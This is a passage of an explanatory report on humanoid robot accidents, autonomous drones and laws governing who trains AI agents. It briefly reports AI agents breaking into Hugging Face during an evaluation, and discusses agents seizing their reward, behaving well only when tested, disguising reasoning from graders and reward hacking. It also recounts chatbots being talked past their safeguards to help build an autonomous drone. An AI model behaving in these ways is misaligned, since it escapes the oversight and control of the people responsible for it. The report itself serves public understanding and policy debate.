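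An RL policy may have kept the robot balanced on one leg while the other leg kicked. But according to the museum, the robot did what the operator told it to. A kick programmed by hand would have hurt just as much, and no one involved has blamed RL. The museum and Anda had some reason to prefer an explanation that blamed one employee, because it drew attention away from their decision to let children stand so close. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* refers to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior" and does not mention the remote.

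China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) found that the museum had no fence, warning line or attendant, and described similar safety gaps elsewhere. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* cover two of the other accidents.

| Date | Place | What happened | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Museum, Xiangyang | A robot kicked a girl in the face | None |
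| February 2026 | Shopping centre, Chengdu | A robot left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised | None |
| March 2026 | Shopping mall, Shaanxi | A dancing robot spun round and hit a boy in the face with its arm | Not reported |
| June 2026 | Amusement park, Urumqi | A robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts show | None |

Unitree also made the robot in Shaanxi and probably the one in Urumqi. No report links any of these accidents to a policy the operator had trained. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes that injury partly to the robot's failure to detect the child. If so, the robot was following a fixed routine that did not adjust for people in its way, and better balance would not have helped. The AI Incident Database lists the cause of the Urumqi accident as not established.

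The park manager whom China Newsweek interviewed under a pseudonym said that anyone who can afford a robot can go into this business. Operating one takes a remote control and hardly any experience. His own park uses a trained operator and a separate safety attendant, and moves people back before any large movement, but he said no common standard requires this. Industry forecasters expected robot rentals in China to grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026.

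In December 2025 a Unitree G1 kicked its operator in the groin while imitating his martial-arts moves. According to one of the reports collected in OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, the cause was a delay between his movement and the robot's. The robot was meant to reproduce a kick, so its policy may have worked as intended.

### Safety standards

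Factories usually make a robot safe by putting it behind a fence and cutting the power when somebody enters. Cutting the power works badly for a robot that balances, because it falls over. Robot Today, a trade publication, points out that the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, assumes an arm fixed in place inside a guarded area.

The international standards body ISO is working on a standard for balancing robots, numbered 25785-1. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group. By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, which normally means at least one more round of drafting and voting. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits it to industrial environments, which a related ISO draft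 defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The standard would therefore not have applied to a kindergarten class in a museum, even if it had already been published.

The standard closest to covering the museum is ISO 13482. The 2014 version deals with personal care robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in general and had reached its final draft by June 2026. It includes requirements based on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's objection that the revision calls for manufacturers to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement. If Lee is right, two manufacturers could both follow the revision and reach quite different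 conclusions about how hard a robot may hit someone.

Prather adds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook both dynamic stability and untrained users. Robot Today considers China's 2026 standards for humanoids ahead of ISO's work. But several months later the park manager still didn't know what he had to do to comply, so the standards had evidently not yet given show operators clear rules.

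Even a rough rule would help. The distance between a robot and the crowd should be at least:

d = v × t + L

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the time the operator needs to notice a problem and stop the robot, and L is how far the robot can reach as it falls. If a 1.3-metre robot moves at 2 metres per second and the operator needs 1.5 seconds, d is 2 × 1.5 + 1.3 = 4.3 metres. A fence strong enough to stop the robot could be closer.

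### Open training tools or strong machines near crowds

The recorded incidents suggest that the main danger comes from selling strong robots for use near crowds. In every accident at a show, a barrier at a sensible distance would probably have prevented the spectator's injury, whatever policy the robot was running. REK's test is the only known case in which a user chose to run an unsuitable policy, and nobody was hurt. No documented injury came from a policy that a student or hobbyist trained with free tools.

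That may partly reflect who gets filmed. A robot that hits a child in a shopping centre is probably more likely to appear on social media than one that hits a doctoral student in a laboratory. Even public accidents can stay hidden for months, as the museum case did. From November 2025 to June 2026, five reported accidents injured people and involved a robot that was definitely or probably made by Unitree. That is about one for every 1,100 humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025, but the true rate could be far higher if most injuries go unreported. Unitree declared in its prospectus, signed in May 2026, that it had had no "major safety accident" since the end of 2025. This doesn't necessarily contradict the reports from February and March, because the phrase appears in a list of events that might affect investors.

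Free tools may have contributed less directly, by helping Unitree itself. The company's public training code builds on NVIDIA's simulator and on open code from ETH Zurich. Unitree spent only about 50 million yuan ($7.4 million) on research and development in 2023, so shared software may have helped a fairly small company make agile robots at a low price. Agility does not require RL, however, as Boston Dynamics' Atlas showed in 2017 when it performed a backflip under conventional control. Open tools probably made such robots cheaper and available sooner, and therefore more common at shows.

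Accidents also happen at companies with plenty of money and expertise. Landymore recalls a whistleblower's claim that a robot at the American company Figure AI malfunctioned and punched a gash in a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes how a Tesla factory robot that somebody had forgotten to switch off pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into him. In both accounts the danger came from a powerful machine close to a person, and the mistake at Tesla had nothing to do with how the robot was trained.

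None of these cases appears to be misuse. An attacker also wouldn't need RL to hurt someone with a robot. The G1 can already kick, and the anonymous developer notes mention UniPwn, a set of Bluetooth flaws that gives an intruder full control of the robot's software.

Wider access to training tools could still matter more in future, because owners who train their own policies will repeat REK's mistake or make new ones, and the machines are getting stronger. In October 2026 Unitree showed its H2-X kicking in a car door, and a day later part of the robot's leg came off during a failed side flip at a public demonstration, according to Mint. The same tools let outsiders develop ways for robots to fall more gently, as the Carnegie Mellon team did. Those methods will protect spectators only if manufacturers adopt them, because a museum that hires a robot for a dance show is unlikely to retrain it.

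## Autonomous drones built by individuals and small teams

A small drone costs less than a humanoid robot and is much better suited to carrying a weapon, so many people who worry about somebody deliberately building a dangerous robot think of drones. Three cases in 2026 added to this worry. A reporter with no engineering training got chatbots to help with a self-guided drone, a small team in Russia used Anthropic's Claude to write software for a drone swarm, and a Russian military drone flying without a pilot killed three people in Ukraine. The term "AI drone", which news reports tend to use for all of these, covers three technologies, and a builder would normally use RL for only one.

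| Technology | What it does | How it usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Flight policy | Turns the drone's position and speed into steering commands | RL in a simulator |
| Vision model | Finds certain objects in a camera picture | Supervised learning from labelled pictures |
| Chatbot | Helps a person plan, write code and fix faults | Text prediction and then further training, including RL, by its developer |

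A drone doesn't need RL to fly by itself, since an ordinary autopilot can follow a list of coordinates.

### Swift

The best-known RL flight policy controls Swift, a racing drone built by researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel. In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera and steer the drone through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes how Swift raced three human champions on a 75-metre course with seven gates.

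Swift separates vision from control. One neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera image, and conventional software combines these with motion-sensor readings and a map of the course to estimate where the drone is. The policy receives 31 numbers rather than the image: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for the previous command. It outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation, which an ordinary flight controller converts into motor speeds.

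The reward at each step is roughly:

r = λ(d_before − d_now) + bonus for facing the next gate − penalty for jerky commands − 5 for a crash

Here d is the distance to the next gate and λ is a weight. The drone gains λ for every metre it moves closer to the gate and loses λ for every metre it drifts back, so its progress rewards for closing a 10-metre gap add up to 10λ whatever path it takes. Flying in circles therefore earns nothing overall, whereas the boat in CoastRunners scored on every lap of its lagoon. Discounting favours closing the gap sooner.

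Training took 100 million simulated steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation with a gaming graphics card. Getting the trained system to work on the real drone was harder. The researchers flew the drone for about 50 seconds in a hall with motion-capture cameras, measured how its sensors and movements differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic errors, three rival methods, two of which also used RL, could not finish a lap, so an RL algorithm was evidently not enough without careful measurements of the real machine.

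Swift won 15 of its 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. Tossing a fair coin 25 times would give 15 or more heads about 21% of the time, so the race results alone show that Swift was about as good as the champions, not clearly better. One of its advantages was that it reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take 220 on average. A drone flying at 22 metres per second travels about 4 metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. Four of Swift's ten losses came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent, which it could not detect.

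A student could afford the training run but probably not the motion-capture hall, and would also need an accurate simulator of their drone. Swift also needed a map of the course, could fail if the lighting changed, and was not trained to recover from a crash.

### Racing drones since Swift

Later teams have removed some of these limits. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that won a contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers provided no motion tracking and allowed only one camera. The drone reached 28 metres per second and beat three human world champions in knockout races, although neither finalist recorded a finishing time in the last race. Its policy has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and runs 500 times a second on the drone's small flight controller.

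The fastest settings were also less reliable. One of the Delft team's fast policies completed five of seven flights (71%), while a slower one completed 88% of 43 flights. In a four-drone race, the drone also flew into a competitor because it couldn't detect other drones.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed that problem by training policies against varied opponents, including earlier versions of themselves. This halved collisions compared with policies trained alone. In four races between three of these drones and a Swiss champion, the drones completed 92% of the distance on average and the human 58%. However, the drones got their own and their rivals' positions from motion-capture cameras, so the result doesn't apply to flying in a street. *SkyDreamer* (2025) goes further in combining vision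 and flight, using RL to train a policy that turns simplified camera images directly into motor commands, with all the computing on board.

Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that such fast flight has obvious military uses, for defence as well as attack, though they hope it will mainly help civilian drones fly further on a battery. But the racing policies only fly drones quickly past objects whose shape and position the designers know in advance. They don't pick anything out of an unfamiliar scene. Someone who wanted a drone to do that would need a vision model, which they could combine with an ordinary autopilot.

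### A reporter's garage drone

Matt Smith, a freelance reporter, spent 11 months trying to build a drone that could find and follow a target without a pilot. Mother Jones, which ran the project with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says he has no engineering background. According to the Bulletin's *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity all agreed to help after some reassurance that the project was research. Smith planned to drop chalk as a stand-in for a weapon.

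The software was easier than the rest of the project. With a chatbot's help, Smith took one day to get a small Nvidia computer to recognise and track a moving object. One chatbot refused when Smith described the plan too plainly, but helped after almost an hour of further conversation. It then added a restriction limiting the program to detection, which Smith deleted.

The hardware took months to get working. Wiring diagrams were wrong or missing, and the drone kept tipping over on take-off. Smith hired freelance experts abroad and another nearby to interpret their advice. In late July 2026 the drone flew well under manual control, so Smith had it follow a preset GPS route by itself. It climbed hundreds of feet, followed the route correctly, then dropped to the ground at full speed a few feet from where it had started, because it had no proper sense of altitude. The article reports no flight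 in which the drone used its vision program to follow anything.

Neither account mentions RL. The drone followed its route by GPS, and Smith added the tracking software in a day without training a flight policy. The project is therefore evidence about how easily people can make drones autonomous and about weak chatbot safeguards, not about RL toolkits.

It is also unclear how much the chatbots helped. Nobody tried the same project with only a search engine and hobbyists' forums, and the hired experts may have solved the most important problems. Somebody planning an attack would have to be more careful about whom to hire. But an experienced hobbyist would have avoided most of the mechanical trouble, and Smith expects AI to get better at the rest within a few years. The Future of Life Institute, which produced the 2017 film *Slaughterbots* about killer drones, helps fund the Bulletin, so the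 magazine's more alarming predictions should be treated with some caution, although the story it published is mostly about failure.

### The Russia-based swarm project

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more skilled group, a small team in Russia that began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team intended the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Anthropic thinks the team's members were freelancers with ties to a regional university, and could not verify their claims of state funding. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the group were used only for ordinary freelance work.

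The team got further with software than Smith did. It tested its code in a simulator and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no test flight or attack, so the project may have been a long way from a working weapon.

The report does not mention RL here either. The team had a simulator and a rented GPU, which are also useful for training a flight policy, but Anthropic describes the simulator as part of the software testing. The only model the report describes the team training was an image classifier, which used ordinary supervised learning on combat footage sorted into enemy and friendly equipment. Anthropic might not have noticed RL work done without Claude, but nothing in the report suggests there was any.

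Anthropic says the people in its weapons cases already had expertise in the hardware they were programming, so Claude seems to have replaced extra programmers rather than knowledge of how to build a drone. This help differs from what Smith wanted and is probably more useful, because a specialist can tell when the code is wrong. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said models had become noticeably better at improving drone software over the past year, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

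The team also depended on training pictures, which in this case were free. In CNA's commentary *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* (2026), doctoral candidate John Heckman points out that journalists and civilians who film a war to document it can't control what others do with the footage. A public RL framework could not have replaced those pictures.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

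On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced attack drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drone is a military weapon, but it used a commercial computer that students and hobbyists also buy. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) gives the Ukrainian investigators' findings, based on New York Times reporting. Wreckage from this and similar strikes contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules but no radio antennas, so nobody could have been steering them. The modules were unencrypted, and officials could read the code that selected targets.

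Operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, and its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The drone killed people even though it missed its target, so the unreliability of such systems is not reassuring.

No public evidence shows that the Molniya's software used RL. The readable code that investigators describe concerned navigation images and target recognition. One expert described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool "trained in simulation" to find specific objects, but that phrase does not necessarily mean RL, because developers also use artificial images to train vision models. Bahnam and colleagues, for example, used supervised learning on 3,500 artificial images and 500 real ones to train a network that finds racing gates.

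The drone failed to avoid a building. RL could improve the next version, but the racing results don't show that it would, because the racing drones had a map of every gate. A state could pay for that research itself, so free RL tools would matter more to a small team. Neither of the two small teams described here is known to have used them.

Sources disagree on whether this was the first killing of its kind. DroneXL cites an analyst who calls it the first documented killing by a Russian self-targeting drone. But New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) had already reported a Ukrainian industry figure's account of a test two years earlier, in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also concludes that Russia has probably used another fully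 autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat.

### On-board computing and police warnings

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the research institute GovAI, is more cautious about what drones can do. It estimates that most drones won't be able to carry AI as capable as today's best general models for at least one to three years, if current trends hold. Better chips are heavier, cost more and use more power. A drone can instead query a large model over a radio link, but an enemy can jam the link, and the answer may come too late. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres during a two-second wait.

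How much memory limits a drone depends on its task. The Delft racing policy has roughly 10,000 parameters, which take up about 20 kilobytes at two bytes each. At the same precision, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up 5.6 terabytes, or about 280 million times as much. Flying fast needs hardly any memory, but a drone that has to interpret an unfamiliar situation may need far more than it can carry.

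*I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) describes a hobby project in which a small toy drone sent its camera pictures over Wi-Fi and Claude chose its next move. The project required no RL by the user. Gorpynich names reaction time, weight and power as the main obstacles to doing this on a serious drone, but hopes the approach will eventually help with search and rescue.

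GovAI's estimate does not provide a safety margin against simpler weapons. A vision model that recognises one kind of object already fits on a drone, as the Zaporizhzhia strike showed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes Ukrainian drones that steer themselves for the last 500 metres, said in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that their image recognition is very different from the AI behind a chatbot. GovAI was also writing about armies, which need drones to work reliably on a battlefield, whereas a terrorist might accept a much higher failure rate.

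In September 2026 the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank in Washington, warned that better AI and cheaper drones were a growing threat to towns and cities. Its director, Chuck Wexler, compared the danger to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the country "paid a terrible price for a failure of imagination". SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026) reports that New York police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, and that police seized hundreds of drones near World Cup matches.

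These numbers show that people often fly drones where they shouldn't, but not how many pilots meant harm or how many drones were flying themselves. New York bans most take-offs, so a tourist's flight to film the skyline may count as illegal. Figures on terrorism are more reassuring. El País (Uruguay)'s *La alarmante mutación del terrorismo en Europa* (2026) reports that EU countries recorded 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025, down from 58, and that most attackers used simple means such as knives, fire, guns or vehicles. However, past counts are a poor guide to the risk of a rare attack with many victims, which is the kind Wexler has in mind.

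GovAI and the police could both be right, because an attacker doesn't need any AI. Choussat (2026) says $500 drones carrying explosives have transformed warfare, even though the technology is still immature. A person can steer such a drone by radio. Autonomy adds to the danger mainly because police may have no radio signal to jam or trace, and no pilot may need to stay nearby. This added danger is the marginal risk from AI, and it is much smaller than the total danger from drones.

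### What chatbot and hardware makers can restrict

Anthropic banned the Russia-based team and introduced new classifiers to detect weapons work. But the team had reached Claude through rented servers that hid its location, and a ban doesn't erase code that users already saved. A separate group in Yemen used Claude to work on guided rockets and built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of that group's requests, partly because its members hid their purpose and spread the work over many sessions.

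Violent uses are hard to detect because harmless drones need much of the same code. A program that keeps a camera pointed at a moving object can help film a cyclist or find a lost hiker. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations about drone programming has a violent purpose, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 110 harmless conversations for every violent one, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A company could use these alarms to decide which accounts to examine, but blocking everyone flagged would mostly punish hobbyists.

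Keeping a model's weights private also prevents customers from running it on a drone. GovAI notes that this hinders legitimate military developers too, and suggests giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer safeguards. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so restrictions by American companies may lead some users to switch to those. One of the Chinese weapons developers in Anthropic's report was already running another model on its own network alongside Claude.

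Hardware makers know less about their customers' plans. Nvidia told Gizmodo that it sells Jetson Orin modules to students, developers and startups and cannot track them after sale (Yildirim, 2026, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*). Nvidia does not sell the modules in Russia, but they can get there through resellers. The company says it will act if it finds a customer breaking American export controls. That might stop a large reseller but would do little to stop one person from buying one module for a garage project. GovAI adds that several competitors offer similar chips, some cheaper or more efficient, so even a complete ban on Nvidia's modules would leave builders with alternatives.

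## Laws and proposals that would limit who trains agents

Chatbot and hardware companies choose their own restrictions, but a government can impose rules on everyone who trains a model. As of December 2026, nobody needs a permit to train an agent with RL in the European Union, California or New York. The main AI laws in these places put duties on developers who use far more computing power than a student or small firm could afford. Several proposals would go further, by banning one kind of agent, requiring safety documents before a training run or making cloud companies check their customers. Meanwhile, some governments are trying to give more researchers access to computing power.

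### The EU's compute thresholds

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

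The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, counts the cumulative computation used for training, so RL adds to the total. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it must update the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated.

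These rules don't cover narrow models, however much computing power is used to train them. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to play only chess or video games. By the same logic, the rules don't apply to a policy that makes a humanoid robot walk or a racing drone fly.

An upper limit on the compute of a training run is easy to work out:

FLOP ≤ number of GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

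Kyle Avery used 552 GPU-hours for the malware-writing model Dante-7B. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this comes to at most 552 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table compares this with three other runs and with the thresholds in the EU (10²⁵) and in California and New York (10²⁶).

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10²⁵ | Times below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
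| Dante-7B | at most 2.0 × 10²¹ | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Example Tinker run on Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 2.6 × 10²¹ | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| First training stage of ROME | about 1.4 × 10²² | 700 | 7,000 |
| RL for DeepSeek-R1 | at most 5.1 × 10²³ | 20 | 200 |

The Tinker figure uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. It is too high because it counts all 2.8 trillion parameters, and the model uses only some of them for each token. The DeepSeek figure assumes that an H800 is as fast as an H100. All four figures leave out the training that produced the starting model.

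At the $2.45 an hour Avery paid, with every chip running at its peak, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $6.8 million and 10²⁶ would cost $68 million. Real runs might reach 40% of peak, which would raise the costs to $17 million and $170 million. The figure for 10²⁵ roughly agrees with the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which put the cost of a run that size at tens of millions of euros.

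### People who modify a model

Most people who train language-model agents start with somebody else's model, so the rule for modifications matters more to them than the main thresholds. The Commission treats them as providers of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Developers often keep that compute figure secret. If the modifier can't find or estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

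The lower of these substitutes is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 17 times the most that Avery could have used. Even DeepSeek's RL would have stayed under the threshold if an outsider had done it. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A third of that is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the upper estimate for the RL. The test may not apply to ROME, because it is for outsiders, and a team linked to Alibaba that trains an Alibaba model might count as the original provider.

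The Commission chose a third because it expected a change of that size to alter a model's behaviour significantly. It made the test relative because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than retraining a small one. It also acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test at first. Modifications that meet it carry fairly light duties, since the new provider of an ordinary model only has to document the changes and the data used to make them.

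Dante-7B shows the weakness of this approach. Avery made it by adding a tiny amount of training to an existing model, and it was several times better than much larger models at evading a security product. The European Commission describes the one-third test as indicative, so it could in principle treat a smaller modification as significant. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning stays outside the rules.

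### Exemptions for open-source models

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The licence must let people use, change and pass on the model. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or its provider charges for access. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

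The open-source exemption probably makes little difference to the safety of RL. The rules for general-purpose models don't require providers to test models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP for dangerous abilities, so open-source providers below that threshold are exempt only from paperwork.

The Commission allows a provider to verify users' identity before they download an open model, as long as this doesn't unfairly exclude people, for example by country of origin. The licence may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. Outflank could have done both with Dante-7B and still called it open. However, the licence must let people who download the model give it to others, so an identity check covers only those who download it from the provider.

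### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. A California Legislature analysis describes it as a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original applied only to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in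 computing power, whereas the final version covers the same models as SB 53.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and RL that the developer adds. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the clause on these penalties mentions only the large developers.

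A frontier developer is a person or company that has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing power on the model, so someone who downloads a very large open-weight model and trains it a little further doesn't seem to count as one. The law also exempts academic research at universities in New York, though few could afford a run of that size.

Neither law would have applied to Avery, the ROME team, the reporter with the garage drone or anyone training a robot to walk. OpenAI is the developer most obviously covered, but its July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the best-documented AI accident, may not count as a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which means serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation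 designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53, which was already in force, has the same definition. A lawyer could argue either side of whether the break-in meets it.

The EU's duty to report serious incidents looks broader, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. One of the two models involved was an internal research model.

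### Powerful models below the threshold

The compute thresholds were meant to identify the most capable models, but it is no longer clear that they do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of these models were trained with far less, and some advanced the state of the art.

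Such a model would not be a frontier model under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so Anthropic would have no legal duty to publish a report on it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, attributes the same statement to another Anthropic founder, Sam McCandlish, and describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. The laws add later RL to the original run, so a few of the models could still exceed the threshold. Anthropic also has to follow the rules for any model that exceeds it. But a company with better algorithms and no model above the threshold could fall outside both laws.

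*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who makes the same criticism of compute as a measure. Much of the recent acceleration has come from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI has suggested measuring pretraining loss instead, which is how badly a model predicts text before any RL, so lower is better. A limit based on loss would at least account for better algorithms.

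Kaplan objects that RL can make a model much more capable without changing this number. His comparison uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

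A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warns that such a limit might push developers to rely more on RL, which carries a risk of reward hacking. He prefers combining tests on finished models, external auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

Lowering the compute thresholds wouldn't solve the problem for small groups. A threshold that included Avery's run would have to be 50 times lower than the amount of compute at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose, and it would also cover many harmless student projects.

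### Banning long-term planners

The most restrictive proposal concerns what an agent is trained to do. In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in Science in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue that governments should not let anyone build a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent. They mean a system, such as an RL agent with a long horizon, that picks plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period. They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build one.

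They start from the fact that people can withhold an agent's reward. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it works under supervision until somebody switches it off, and 1,000 points if it takes control of its own reward. If a failed attempt forfeits the 10 points but carries no other penalty, trying has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above 1%. An agent that counts only the next 10 points has no such incentive. The argument applies only to agents that plan well enough to see the opportunity and have a real chance of succeeding.

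Cohen and colleagues argue that testing doesn't help much, because a capable agent may recognise an artificial test and behave well until it is over, while a test realistic enough to be informative may let the agent do real damage. The OpenAI incident partly supports this, since the agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. But they were also poorly contained, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A well-sealed test can still reveal many faults in an agent that isn't good at hiding them.

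It would be hard to write the ban down. The obvious technical measure of a planning horizon is the discount factor γ, which gives an effective horizon of roughly:

1 / (1 − γ) steps

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent's effective planning horizon is about 100 steps. That is 2 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second, but an hour and 40 minutes for a computer agent that acts once a minute. With γ = 0.9999, they look ahead 200 seconds and about a week. A regulator would therefore have to know how fast an agent acts and how long its tasks last, as well as how capable it is. Language-model agents complicate this further because there is no agreed measure of how much RL turns a model that imitates text into a planner.

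The economic objection is probably more serious politically. The leading companies already sell agents that work for hours, and they compete to offer agents that can handle longer tasks. A ban in one country might also just move the work elsewhere.

Of the earlier cases, only OpenAI's agents come close to what Cohen and colleagues fear. Dante-7B writes one program at a time, ROME was a modest coding agent, and the walking and racing policies look only a short way ahead. The controls on resources could still affect small groups if they extended to the strong open-weight models those groups build on.

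### Safety documents before an RL run

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier RL run. The eventual aim is to produce safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

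OpenAI's guidelines deal with training tasks, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express reports that developers should search their tasks for ways to cheat and make graders penalise cheating. They should also hide the model's reasoning from automatic graders, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to disguise it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the review process. Someone other than the main author of the safety case writes a report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to reply. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can stop the run.

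These rules are for frontier models, so they wouldn't apply to small groups as written. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise leaves out companies that build products on someone else's frontier model. But a law could extend them, and it is worth asking what one person working alone could do:

| Guideline | Feasible for one person? |
|---|---|
| Check the tasks and grader for ways to cheat | Yes, though it takes time |
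| Hide the model's reasoning from the grader | Yes |
| Store records so that nobody can alter them | Yes, with write-once storage |
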